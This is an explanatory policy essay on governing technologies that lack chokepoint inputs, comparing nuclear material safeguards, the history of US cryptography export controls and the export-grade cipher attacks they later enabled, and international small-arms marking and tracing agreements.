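# Governing technologies that lack chokepoint inputs, from small arms to cryptography

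## Testing whether a technology has a chokepoint

Nonproliferation policy tries to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading to more states or people. In the best-known case, nuclear weapons, governments have relied heavily on guarding material. Every nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium, plutonium, or a rarer material from the same industry. Few countries can produce highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can weigh and count both. Such a material is a chokepoint input, meaning that nobody can make the technology without it, few suppliers control it, and authorities can watch and stop its movement.

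Many other technologies that worry governments have no such input. They include small arms (weapons one person can carry and fire, such as pistols and rifles), strong cryptography (methods of scrambling data so that only the holder of a key can read it), commercial drones, and guns 3D-printed at home. Governments have instead restricted exports, marked weapons, licensed buyers, controlled parts, banned the publication of designs, required manufacturers to build limits into products, and invested in defence. Several of these are supply-side controls, which act on makers, sellers or exporters rather than users. Such controls are hard to design because the technologies are dual-use, with both civilian and military or criminal uses. A similar problem now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers see computing power as the counterpart of uranium.

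### How inspectors guard nuclear material

Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. In *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, edited by Harris (2016), the nuclear policy scholar James Acton writes that specialists call uranium highly enriched above 20 per cent, and that a practical warhead needs at least 80 per cent. Plutonium forms in reactors, and a state must separate it chemically from spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Alternatives such as uranium-233, which the United States has tested in warheads, also come from reactors and separation plants.

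A state that wants a bomb needs an enrichment plant, a reprocessing plant, or a supplier that has one. On Acton's count, nine states operated both kinds of plant, five only enriched and one only reprocessed, although 71 states and Taiwan held enough nuclear material to require regular attention from inspectors. The first plants were also conspicuous. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said in a 2025 lecture that K-25, an enrichment plant built for the Manhattan Project, covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people and used three times as much electricity as Detroit to make enough uranium for about 20 weapons a year.

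The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* describes inspections that extended even to selected facilities in the five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

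IAEA inspectors count nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, the usual reactor fuel. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, warns against reading these figures as the minimum for a bomb. The agency defines them as approximate amounts for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", with an allowance for losses in manufacture. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted that figure, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, which the agency's budget could hardly cover. The IAEA's figure is therefore partly a political compromise over how much inspection states will pay for.

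The counting method, material accountancy, rests on a physical fact: enrichment moves uranium-235 around but does not create or destroy it. For any period,

F × x_F = P × x_P + W × x_W

where F, P and W are the masses of uranium in the feed, the product and the waste, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that stream. Suppose a plant takes in 8,600 kg of natural uranium at 0.7 per cent. That holds 60.2 kg of uranium-235. If the plant delivers 1,000 kg of fuel at 4.5 per cent (45 kg) and leaves 7,600 kg of waste at 0.2 per cent (15.2 kg), the books balance. If the inspectors find only 40 kg in the product, 5 kg is missing, and the operator has to explain it.

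Nuclear material accounts never balance exactly, because measurements carry errors. Inspectors cannot check everything, so they check samples and can offer only statistical confidence. The problem grows with the amount of material. An error of one per cent on ten tonnes of uranium-235 is 100 kg, which is more than a significant quantity even for low-enriched uranium.

Safeguards also cannot physically stop anyone. Acton repeats a common comparison of safeguards to burglar alarms rather than door locks. They are meant to deter states by threatening early exposure, which works only if exposure has consequences. Kemp doubts that there would always be time to respond. A full-size commercial plant of the Dutch type could make material for 800 bombs a year, or a little over two a day. Its operators would need about a day to reconnect the machines for weapons-grade output. They would have enough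 material for the first bomb after about a day and a half in total, possibly before diplomats had met to discuss the inspectors' report.

### Five questions to ask of an input

Nuclear governance works as far as it does because several conditions hold at once, and one can identify them by imagining each one missing in turn.

1. Is the input necessary? If some bombs worked without fissile material, guarding it would only steer builders towards those designs.
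2. Is it hard to substitute? A gun needs a barrel, but many metals and many methods will produce one, so a rule about any one metal achieves little.
3. Do few suppliers hold it? With many sellers, a refusal by one is a sale for another.
4. Can authorities detect it? They must be able to notice its production and movement, and preferably to measure the amount.
5. Can the holders withhold it? A kilogram of plutonium in one vault is not in another. A published formula can be in every library at once.

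Most of these questions have a direct precedent in writing on AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can use compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models) to govern AI because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by a concentrated supply chain. The paper also argues at length that compute matters greatly for the most capable models. Its concentration criterion matches the question about few suppliers, and excludability matches the question about withholding. The five-part test treats quantifiability as part of detection, and it has a separate question about substitution because an input can be indispensable even when any particular version of it is replaceable.

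Eliza Gheorghe argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that sellers of nuclear technology who compete for market share will loosen their terms because each fears losing the customer. A buyer with several possible suppliers can set them against one another. According to Gheorghe, only great powers can restrain such a market, and only when they are willing to cooperate or one of them dominates.

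AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) applies a similar logic to the nuclear regime as a whole, describing it as an export cartel that can work only while its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. The commentary adds that export controls reward people who find substitutes. An input that passes all five questions today may therefore fail one later, partly because of the controls on it.

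### Applying the test

The table takes the most plausible candidate input for each technology.

| Technology | Candidate input | Necessary | Hard to substitute | Held by few | Detectable | Possible to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes at declared plants, poorly at small hidden ones | Mostly |
| Small arms | Steel, machine tools, ammunition | Yes | No for steel and tools, partly for ammunition | No | No | No |
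| Strong cryptography | A known algorithm and a computer | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Commercial drones | Motors, batteries, flight controllers | Yes | No | Partly | Poorly | Poorly |
| 3D-printed guns | Printer, plastic, design file | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Necessity is the easy question, since every technology needs something. The differences lie in the other columns.

The test small arms fail most clearly is whether governments can withhold them. More than a billion are in circulation, and a well-kept rifle works for decades, so even a government that stopped all production would still face the existing stock. Ammunition comes closest to a chokepoint because shooters use it up, but too many countries manufacture it, and hobbyists can reload spent cartridges at home.

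Cryptography fails every test after necessity. The input is mathematics, and the equipment is whatever computer or telephone the user already owns. Herbert Lin reaches the same conclusion about cyber weapons in his chapter of the volume edited by Harris. They need no special material or facility, high-school students have been writing them for decades, and Lin sees no meaningful choke points at which a government could intervene. Governments still tried to treat encryption as an export good, reasoning that the products, at least, crossed borders.

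Commercial drones come closer to passing the test than the other three. Chinese manufacturers make most small drones and many of the parts, so "held by few" is partly true. But drones fail on substitution and withholding, because a drone motor is much like a motor for a toy or a camera mount, and resellers can pass it on. *Drawing Lessons for Nuclear Export Controls and Safeguards*, a conference paper on drones in the war in Ukraine, reports that makers of military drones bought foreign parts on the international market, often openly, and that secondary markets made the trade even harder to track.

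3D-printed guns combine the control problems of small arms and cryptography. The printer and plastic are ordinary consumer goods with many makers, and anyone can copy the design file. Some designs use a few metal components from commercial gun makers, and regulators can target those components, but other designs were created specifically to avoid them.

Whether a technology has a chokepoint is a matter of degree. Harris borrows an idea from a 2006 study by the US National Academy of Sciences and places technologies on a line from most to least amenable to nonproliferation, running from nuclear weapons through biological weapons to cyber weapons. Technologies also move along the line. In the preface to the same volume, Robert Rosner remarks that what used to be high-precision manufacturing is now a commodity, and cites workshops with computer-controlled machine tools that a well-funded terrorist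 group could afford.

### Whether the nuclear chokepoint still holds

That drift has affected uranium too. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could build a basic gas centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or materials that export controls can cover. A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a tube, which presses the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall so that operators can draw off gas slightly richer in uranium-235. Connecting many machines in a chain multiplies the effect. By Kemp's later figures, about 2,500 centrifuges in a space the size of a school gymnasium match the output of K-25.

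Kemp's historical study covered about twenty national programmes. *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, by Jenkins, reports that 13 of them succeeded on their own, while Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports 14. In the lecture, Kemp said the programmes took an average of about 24 months to go from nothing to a machine good enough for a bomb plant. The slowest programme, Australia's, took about six years, but it never employed more than six people, none of whom had worked in the field before.

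Small centrifuge plants are also hard to find. They draw little power and need no special building. They also run below atmospheric pressure, so a leak pulls air in and lets out almost nothing to detect. American intelligence did not officially conclude that the Soviet Union had centrifuges until 34 years after the first Soviet plant. China's programme went unnoticed for roughly 21 years.

The cost of uranium enrichment is disputed. Kemp suggests that a plant for one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million, in a passage from the 2014 article reproduced in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). Acton puts the cost of developing enrichment on a meaningful scale at a few hundred million dollars or more. Kemp's figure covers a minimal plant, while Acton's covers a whole development effort. Many governments spend even the higher amount on a single large public project.

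If the barrier has fallen this far, something else must explain why so few states have nuclear weapons. Kemp attributes it to political restraint. Asked in MIT News' *3 Questions* why countries such as Italy and Sweden had developed centrifuges but never built weapons, he replied that most countries with the capability had stopped short. In his view, most states that can make a bomb value their economic and security ties with the United States and others more than an arsenal, and many regard forgoing nuclear weapons as part of responsible conduct. Kemp concludes that governments should put more effort into addressing the security threats and desire for status that lead states to want a bomb.

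The main reply is *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, in which the political scientist Alexander Montgomery calls the spread of centrifuges, on balance, a nonproliferation success. His case study is A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who stole centrifuge plans from the European consortium Urenco and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The stolen design was complicated, incomplete and already obsolete, and it came without its designers' practical knowledge. Pakistan dropped a simpler machine of its own for the stolen design and took six years to finish, while independent programmes with simple designs took an average of two. Iran did not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009.

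Because Khan's customers all used the same parts, intelligence agencies could track those parts. American and British services had penetrated his network by 2000. In 2003 they tracked parts from a factory onto a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and had it intercepted on its way to Libya.

Montgomery's evidence is good, but it concerns states that copied or bought their machines. Kemp's comparison of six years with two implies that a state that builds a simple machine itself avoids both the delay and the paper trail. Montgomery shows that many states do not do this because they doubt their own industry and hope for a shortcut. Export controls therefore have a real function, but it depends on those states' misjudgement. The two also disagree about whether heat can reveal a plant. Kemp holds that a small plant has no suspicious heat signature, while Montgomery believes that heat probably led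 analysts to Kangson, a suspected North Korean enrichment site.

Gheorghe offers a rival explanation for the same record. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, when another gave them up. Gheorghe attributes the slowdown to great powers learning to police the market, first together and later under American dominance. But by Kemp's account the technical barrier was disappearing just as the slowdown began, so the slowdown is equally consistent with restraint. Ten cases are too few to separate the two explanations, and Gheorghe's study deliberately does not address why states want the weapons.

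Technology and motive are also hard to separate. In the 2025 lecture, Kemp estimated that a country with civilian nuclear power has about a 62 per cent chance of eventually pursuing a weapon or the option of one. The figure comes from dividing the roughly 20 weapons programmes that drew on civilian technology, about 80 per cent of some 25, by the 32 countries in the sample that had nuclear power. The estimate is crude, and it does not show that reactors cause weapons programmes, since some governments bought reactors because they already wanted the option. If it is even roughly right, though, a rule about who may buy enrichment equipment can influence whether governments come to want a weapon.

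Nextgov reports that Kemp still finds controls useful against high-performance centrifuges and against routes to the bomb that do not use centrifuges, and that in weakly organised states such as Libya they can worsen a programme's internal problems. By the five questions, fissile material is still a chokepoint, but the equipment for making it becomes less of one every decade.

### What counts as success

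The dispute is partly about what supply-side control is meant to achieve. Someone who expects it to keep every determined state from getting the bomb will call it a failure, while someone who expects it to delay such a state by several years may call it a success on the same evidence. Five measures help distinguish these judgements.

Prevention means that an actor who wants the capability never gets it. It is the most demanding measure and the hardest to verify, because an observer must know that the actor wanted the capability and would otherwise have obtained it. Sweden's lack of nuclear weapons is weak evidence that export controls work if Sweden chose to stop pursuing them.

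Delay means that the actor gets the capability later. It lengthens the lead time, the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Delay has value only if someone uses that interval. A government, for example, might use it to build defences or negotiate. AI Frontiers stresses this point about export controls, which it describes as a way to gain time before competitors catch up.

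One measure of a control is whether it makes a technology more expensive, increases the skilled labour needed to make it, or lowers its quality. According to Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, Kemp accepts that controls force states to develop centrifuges at home, work through the faults themselves and settle for poorer machines. Controls fail on this measure when the black-market price is close to the legal one, or when a home-made version performs as well as the controlled one.

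With better attribution, investigators can more often establish who made, supplied or used an item. The operation against Khan's network succeeded at this after prevention had already failed in Pakistan. Serial numbers on guns serve the same purpose.

Agreements about conduct aim to reduce harm, meaning fewer deaths or smaller losses, even though the capability has spread. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) cites the agreement on incidents at sea between the United States and the Soviet Union, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres but let both navies keep their ships.

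A tool that fails at prevention can still do well on another measure, but improving one measure can also worsen another. Strict export controls raise a buyer's costs, but they may also lead the buyer to manufacture at home. If the buyer then orders nothing from abroad, investigators have no shipments to trace.

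## Restricting exports of strong cryptography

Although cryptography has no chokepoint input, the United States restricted exports of encryption products for about fifty years. It had leverage because American companies dominated the world market for computers and software.

An encryption key is a secret number, and its length is the number of bits (binary digits) it contains. In the 1990s, most American export rules for encryption depended on key length.

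### Encryption as a munition

After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of cryptographic equipment were governments and armed forces, and the United States put all cryptography on its Munitions List alongside weapons. The State Department ran the list and took advice on encryption from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes how these controls affected companies. An exporter needed a licence that named the product and the actual customer, but many manufacturers sold through resellers, who did not know the final buyers or would not name them. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a business would spend buying a major computer system. Officials could block a sale even if the customer could easily buy something similar elsewhere, because the law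 did not require them to consider whether a refusal would work.

The Commerce Department controlled exports of dual-use goods under milder rules than the State Department's. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study Congress requested, compares the two regimes. Commerce had to decide within 120 days and consider whether foreign firms sold an equivalent product, and exporters could challenge its decisions before a judge. The State Department had no deadline and no judicial review. Commerce also reviewed a product only once, which made it far simpler to sell abroad. Much of the later argument was therefore about which department's list a product belonged on.

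The State Department loosened its export rules in stages. From 1983 one licence could cover several customers. By 1990 the department had stopped controlling products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for money transactions, because officials thought the financial system worth protecting.

The largest concession to the software industry came in 1992. Diffie and Landau describe it as a deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a maker of cryptographic software, while the National Research Council lists it as an agreement with the Software Publishers Association. Mass-market software could move to the Commerce list if it used one of two RSA ciphers, RC2 or RC4, with a 40-bit key, and if users could not alter the encryption. To check a product, the State Department sent the company test data and a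 random key, and the company returned the encrypted data. The product qualified if the result matched the known answer. The council's committee looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit figure, found none, and concluded that it was most likely a political compromise.

### What 40 bits were worth

A 40-bit key is one of 2^40 possible numbers, or about 1.1 trillion. If the cipher is well designed, an attacker can do little better than try the keys one by one, a method called brute force. Each added bit doubles the work. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in a month or so. The main alternative was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher that the American government had adopted in 1977. For the same computer,

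2^56 ÷ 2^40 = 2^16 = 65,536

and 65,536 months is about 5,500 years.

The one-month estimate seems to assume too fast a computer. Trying 1.1 trillion keys in 30 days requires testing about 420,000 a second. In January 1996 a student at MIT broke a 40-bit key with an $83,000 graphics computer that tested 830,000 keys a second. That machine would have needed 15 days to try every key, and the student found the right one after eight. An ordinary computer in 1992 was probably less than half as fast. The ratio of 65,536 is the same at any speed.

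The table applies the student's rate to the key lengths that governments later argued over.

| Key length | Number of keys, compared with 40 bits | Time to try them all at 830,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1 | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 65,536 | 2,750 years |
| 64 bits | 16.8 million | 700,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3 × 10^26 | 10^25 years |

These times are for one machine, but brute force is easy to divide among many. A hundred thousand of Diffie and Landau's 1992 computers would get through the 56-bit keys in about 20 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a January 2001 report to Congress, records that a network of nearly 100,000 personal computers on the internet broke a 56-bit key in 22 hours and 15 minutes. Keys of 40 bits offered little protection by then, since someone had broken one in three and a half hours in January 1997. Under any fixed limit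 on key length, keys lose the equivalent of one bit of protection each time attackers double their computing power. At 128 bits there are so many keys that adding computers makes no practical difference.

Even weak encryption caused trouble for the NSA. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment must select messages to record within a fraction of a second. When few people encrypt, an encrypted message stands out and the equipment records it. If even a few per cent of the world's traffic used 40-bit keys, the equipment could no longer sort messages by content, and the recordings would fill its disks. Breaking one message in a month is useful against a known target but not for searching millions of messages. The 40-bit limit therefore left encryption too weak to protect a company's product plans but too strong for mass surveillance if many people used it.

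### Why an export rule weakened security at home

American law never limited the encryption people could use inside the United States, but the export rules still weakened the encryption available to them. Diffie and Landau give three reasons. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products it could export. Security works best when engineers build it in from the start, so it is hard to add a strong cipher to a finished export version. And maintaining two versions of a product is expensive, particularly when they have to communicate with each other.

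The National Research Council adds that writing the second version cost relatively little. Most of the extra expense came later, in marketing, manufacturing and support. A separate American version made sense only if enough Americans would pay for stronger encryption, and few companies thought they would.

Netscape, which made a leading web browser, did produce two versions. The boxed version sold in shops supported 128-bit keys. The one on the internet had to stay within the export limit because foreigners could download it. Downloading was easier, so most American users had the weak version too. Microsoft shipped its Windows NT 4 operating system worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace the module, but the committee expected many would not.

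Communication across borders made the problem worse. If an American company used strong encryption at headquarters and its foreign partner had only the export version, a spy could attack the partner's end. Programs with strong encryption also often had to support weak encryption so that they could work with export versions.

The rules affected products that officials did not want to restrict. Kerberos, a widely used program for verifying users' identities, had an optional encryption feature. To avoid breaking the law, most sites that distributed it removed all the cryptographic code, including the part that checked identities. Companies had trouble predicting what officials would allow, partly because the reasons for a refusal could be secret. One firm asked for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts expected quick approval, but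 more than a year later the firm was still waiting.

In written evidence to the committee, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) acknowledged that export controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption products in the United States. Diffie and Landau argue that officials came to use the controls at least as much for their effect at home as abroad. The Congressional Research Service also describes export policy as an indirect way to influence what Americans could buy. Congress had never come close to restricting domestic encryption, but the executive branch could change export rules without new legislation.

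### From 56 bits to no limit

In November 1996 President Bill Clinton ordered the transfer of commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department. Companies had wanted this for years, but the State Department staff who had handled encryption moved to Commerce too, and the Justice Department gained a role in licensing decisions.

The Clinton administration also tried to use the new rules to promote key escrow, a scheme in which a third party keeps a copy of encryption keys so that the state can obtain them. Its earlier attempt, a telephone encryption chip called Clipper, had found few buyers. Under the new rules, a company could export 56-bit products for two years if it promised to develop a system with escrow, which officials now called "key recovery". The government granted licences for six months at a time and renewed them only if the company was making progress. Products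 that already had escrow could use keys of any length. According to Tech Monitor, Netscape, Digital Equipment and Trusted Information Systems agreed to these terms.

The policy ended before its two years were up. In September 1998 the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products without escrow, after a single review, to every country except seven that it accused of supporting terrorism. Diffie and Landau call the change too little, too late. Customers around the world now wanted 128-bit encryption, and strong encryption seemed to cost no more to build or run than weak encryption.

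The administration was also trying to get other governments to adopt similar controls. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies had coordinated export controls through a committee known as COCOM. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had looser procedures and 33 members, including former Soviet-bloc countries. In December 1998 the members agreed to free mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits, which implied that they would control anything longer. American negotiators considered this a victory because several members had not previously restricted encryption at all. But Koops notes in *Crypto Law Survey* that a Wassenaar decision takes effect in a member country only after that country puts it into national law.

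The restrictions on key length ended soon afterwards. Vice President Al Gore announced the change on 16 September 1999, and the Commerce Department issued the rules on 14 January 2000. They relied on the type of product and the type of customer:

- A company could export retail products with keys of any length to non-government customers after a one-time review. If it heard nothing for 30 days, it could ship.
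- The department defined retail products as those sold widely and in volume, without customisation for each buyer or extensive support after the sale.
- Products for protecting communications infrastructure did not count as retail, and sales to foreign governments still needed a licence.
- Programmers could publish source code, the human-readable form of a program, on the internet if they notified the department.

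Diffie and Landau consider this a clever compromise. Individuals and small companies gained access to strong encryption, while the government kept some control over equipment for national communication networks, which were the NSA's main targets.

### Why the government gave way

The internet, more than anything else, increased the policy's drawbacks. Online shops, banks and their customers needed encryption, and people could now easily send software across borders without a shipment that customs officers could inspect. An official had once asked that an American download site keep out foreign users by checking where they connected from, or by changing the folder's name every few minutes.

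Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and modify, also weakened the controls. The licensing system was designed for identifiable manufacturers selling finished products, not for programmers scattered across several countries. If Americans released an operating system without encryption, foreigners could add it. The government also risked losing in court. The graduate student Daniel Bernstein had persuaded a federal appeals court that the First Amendment protected his encryption code, although the court later withdrew that opinion.

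The companies' main commercial argument was foreign competition. The National Research Council heard of one case in which an American bank wanted encryption for its branch in China. The State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss company won the contract. Network Associates, the American owner of the encryption program PGP, arranged for a Swiss company to write its own version from a published book. Network Associates believed this was legal because the book was exportable and the Swiss programmers had received no technical help.

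Europe helped loosen American export controls in two stages. Around the time of the Wassenaar agreement, details emerged of Echelon, an American and British-led surveillance network that targeted commercial communications. Many Europeans suspected the United States of spying for its own companies, and their governments became less willing to follow American encryption policy. Then, in June 2000, the European Union freed encryption exports among its members and several close trading partners. This came too late to explain the January 2000 rules, but the following month the Clinton administration lifted licensing requirements for the same destinations.

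Congress put real but limited pressure on the administration to relax the controls. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston 2015), a history published by the think tank New America, cites the 258 House sponsors of the SAFE Act, a bill to relax the controls. That was a majority, but short of the 290 votes needed to override a presidential veto. The Congressional Research Service also found that five House committees had produced conflicting versions of the bill, two of which strengthened the president's power to restrict exports. By changing the rules itself, the administration avoided a law that would have limited its discretion.

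Two groups inside the government had also lost enthusiasm. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but companies would not build good encryption into ordinary products they could not export. The intelligence agencies had seen the official argument shift from foreign spying, which is awkward to defend in public, to catching terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. Policies designed for the police relied on court orders in individual cases, which offered little to an agency that wanted to search large volumes of foreign traffic. Diffie and Landau believe that the NSA's support weakened as a result.

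Diffie and Landau also mention electoral politics, since Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. They do not rank these causes, and the events came too close together to separate their effects. The internet probably mattered most, because it strengthened nearly all the other causes.

### Whether the controls worked

Diffie and Landau conclude that export controls prevented widespread use of cryptography for forty of their fifty years. Their conclusion carries some weight because both opposed the controls. Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company.

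The fact that few people used encryption does not prove that export controls were the cause. The National Research Council's committee observed that few people used it in the United States either, where it was legal at any strength. The committee thought the export rules and a lack of interest in security were probably both responsible. The comparison with the United States cannot isolate the effect of the controls, because they had also weakened the products sold there.

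The committee found that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption abroad. American companies accounted for more than half of the world's sales of information technology, and very few foreign companies sold general-purpose software with encryption built in. Critics cited a survey by Trusted Information Systems, a security company, that found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. Many were separate security programs, which were less convenient and so used less often. The committee studied brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found serious weaknesses. One British program accepted a key of a single character, and an Israeli one came with a master password from the manufacturer. The committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were better.

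The foreign supply improved quickly. By June 1999 researchers at George Washington University had found more than 800 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, at least 167 of them strong, and judged their quality comparable to that of American products. The committee's finding of a useful delay was reasonable in 1996 but harder to defend by 1999.

The controls also had the most effect on people who used whatever software came with their computer. Major powers wrote their own ciphers, the committee thought hostile states were the most likely to pirate American software, and a determined individual could download a program. From the NSA's point of view, the controls were still worthwhile. The committee gave a similar explanation for the government's long investigation of Philip Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, saying that two copies of a good encryption program abroad posed no plausible threat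 but 20 million might.

For a time, the few American companies that made popular software were something like a chokepoint for cryptography. Governments could not control access to encryption, but they could influence whether popular software used it by default. They lost this influence as other suppliers caught up.

Kehl and her colleagues, whose institute campaigns for strong encryption, think the policy had large costs and little benefit. They cite a 1998 study by the Economic Strategy Institute that projected losses to the American economy of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. The projection included slower growth in other industries and savings that businesses would miss, so most of it depended on guesses about how businesses would use the internet. Nobody could check it against results because the rules changed in 2000. The National Research Council's committee could not estimate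 the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, but thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a plausible minimum.

Neither Diffie and Landau nor Kehl and her colleagues quantify the intelligence that the delay preserved, so it is hard to compare with the cost. The government also hoped that key escrow would spread during the delay. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of the controls expected a new generation of products with escrow to displace those without it. Companies and customers rejected escrow, so the government gained only the intelligence it collected during the delay.

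### The damage from export-grade ciphers

Weak ciphers remained in use after the export rules that had led to them ended. Engineers had built "export-grade" options into Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) and its successor, Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocols that secure HTTPS web connections. The first version of TLS still included these options when it appeared in 1999, shortly before the controls ended. Many web server operators left the options switched on so that old browsers could connect.

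Between 2015 and 2016, researchers published three attacks that exploited websites' continued support for export-grade encryption. In the first two, FREAK and Logjam, the attacker sits between a browser and a website and alters the browser's opening message so that it appears to ask for this weaker encryption.

FREAK exploited RSA, a public-key method in which the browser uses the server's public key to send a secret. Export rules had limited RSA keys to 512 bits. Public keys must be much longer than ordinary keys to give the same protection, and Diffie and Landau equate a 64-bit ordinary key with a public key of about 650 bits. Faulty browsers accepted the short key even though they had never asked for it. In the conference presentation *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian estimated that an attacker could break such a key for about $100 and then impersonate the website.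 On 3 March 2015, 36.7 per cent of HTTPS servers with certificates that browsers trusted still supported export-grade RSA. The share was 6.5 per cent a week later and 1.8 per cent a year later.

Logjam attacked Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which two computers use a large prime number to agree on a secret over an open line. The export version limited the prime to 512 bits. A server signs the message that contains the prime, but the signature does not cover the choice between normal and export-grade encryption, so a browser could not tell that an attacker had changed its request from one to the other. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that in March 2015, 8.4 per cent of the 539,000 HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable, and 92 per cent of the vulnerable sites used one of two primes. After a week of calculations for each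 prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

The third attack used SSL version 2, a 1995 protocol that engineers had replaced within a year. Its export ciphers sent all but 40 bits of the key unencrypted. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker could use a server's support for this protocol to decrypt modern connections that relied on the same RSA key. The attack took about 2^50 steps, roughly a thousand times the work of trying every 40-bit key, and the researchers did it in under eight hours on rented computers for $440. They found that 33 per cent of all HTTPS servers were vulnerable, and 22 per cent of those with trusted certificates. According to Adrian's figures, only 17 per cent of HTTPS servers still supported the old protocol, but many others were vulnerable because they shared a key with a server that did. Operators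 responded more slowly than they had to FREAK, and 28 per cent of all HTTPS servers remained vulnerable more than three weeks after the announcement.

These percentages count servers that an attacker could have exploited, not people who lost data. The export rules were only part of the cause. FREAK also required faulty browsers, Logjam a flaw in the design of TLS, and DROWN the reuse of keys. Operators had also had fifteen years to disable the old ciphers. Still, Adrian is right that FREAK would not have existed without the regulations, and Kehl and her colleagues trace both FREAK and Logjam to the decision to split encryption into domestic and export grades. A government that requires a weakened version of a security product may be unable to withdraw it later.

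### The rules that remain

The United States still controls exports of encryption, mainly through the Commerce Department. The undated *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls* lists three classes: equipment (5A002), software (5D002), and the technology for developing or producing either (5E002). Products that keep information confidential can be subject to national security and counter-terrorism controls, and to separate controls specific to encryption. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export to that person's country even if nothing leaves the United States. Encryption also remains on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list.

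For most ordinary software, the distinctions drawn in 2000 still matter more than key length. Companies can usually sell mass-market products abroad without an individual licence, although some must submit a product for review or report on it. Officials more tightly control specialised network equipment, sales to certain foreign governments, and exports to countries under American embargo. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped the notification requirement for most published source code that uses standard encryption.

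## Marking small arms and licensing their buyers

A gun is easier to regulate than an encryption program because it is a physical object. Its maker can stamp a serial number on it, and someone has to hand it to the buyer. Governments therefore require makers to mark guns and sellers to keep records, so police can find out where a weapon left the legal trade. Many governments also license buyers and dealers.

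Marking and licensing work only if illegal guns were once legal. Most illicit weapons were originally made, imported or owned legally, according to *Towards BMS7* (2021) by IANSA, an international coalition of groups that campaign on small arms. Specialists call the move from legal to illegal hands diversion.

### Four international agreements

In July 2001, states meeting in New York adopted the United Nations' *Programme of Action to Prevent, Combat and Eradicate the Illicit Trade* (2001) in small arms. They agreed to make illegal manufacture, possession and trade a crime, to require licensed manufacturers to put a unique mark on every weapon, and to keep records "for as long as possible". They also promised to consider the risk of diversion before approving exports, to regulate the brokers who arrange sales, and to secure their armies' and police forces' stocks.

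The Programme of Action is a political commitment, so a government that ignores it does not violate a treaty. Small Arms Survey (2006), a yearbook from a Geneva research centre, reports considerable support for negotiating a legally binding agreement on tracing, but the final text only recommended that the UN study whether a tracing instrument was feasible. Human Rights Watch called the result a "Program of Inaction" (Small Arms Survey 2002).

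The feasibility study led to the United Nations' International Tracing Instrument (2005) for illicit small arms, which is also only politically binding but is much more detailed. Every new weapon must carry its maker's name, the country of manufacture and a serial number, or a code of symbols and digits that identifies the country. The mark must be visible without tools and should be on a part whose destruction would permanently disable the gun, such as the frame or receiver, which holds the firing mechanism. States must keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and all other records for at least 20, and companies that close must hand over their records. A state that receives a tracing request must answer promptly. It may refuse to protect national security, a criminal investigation or confidential information, but it must give its reasons.

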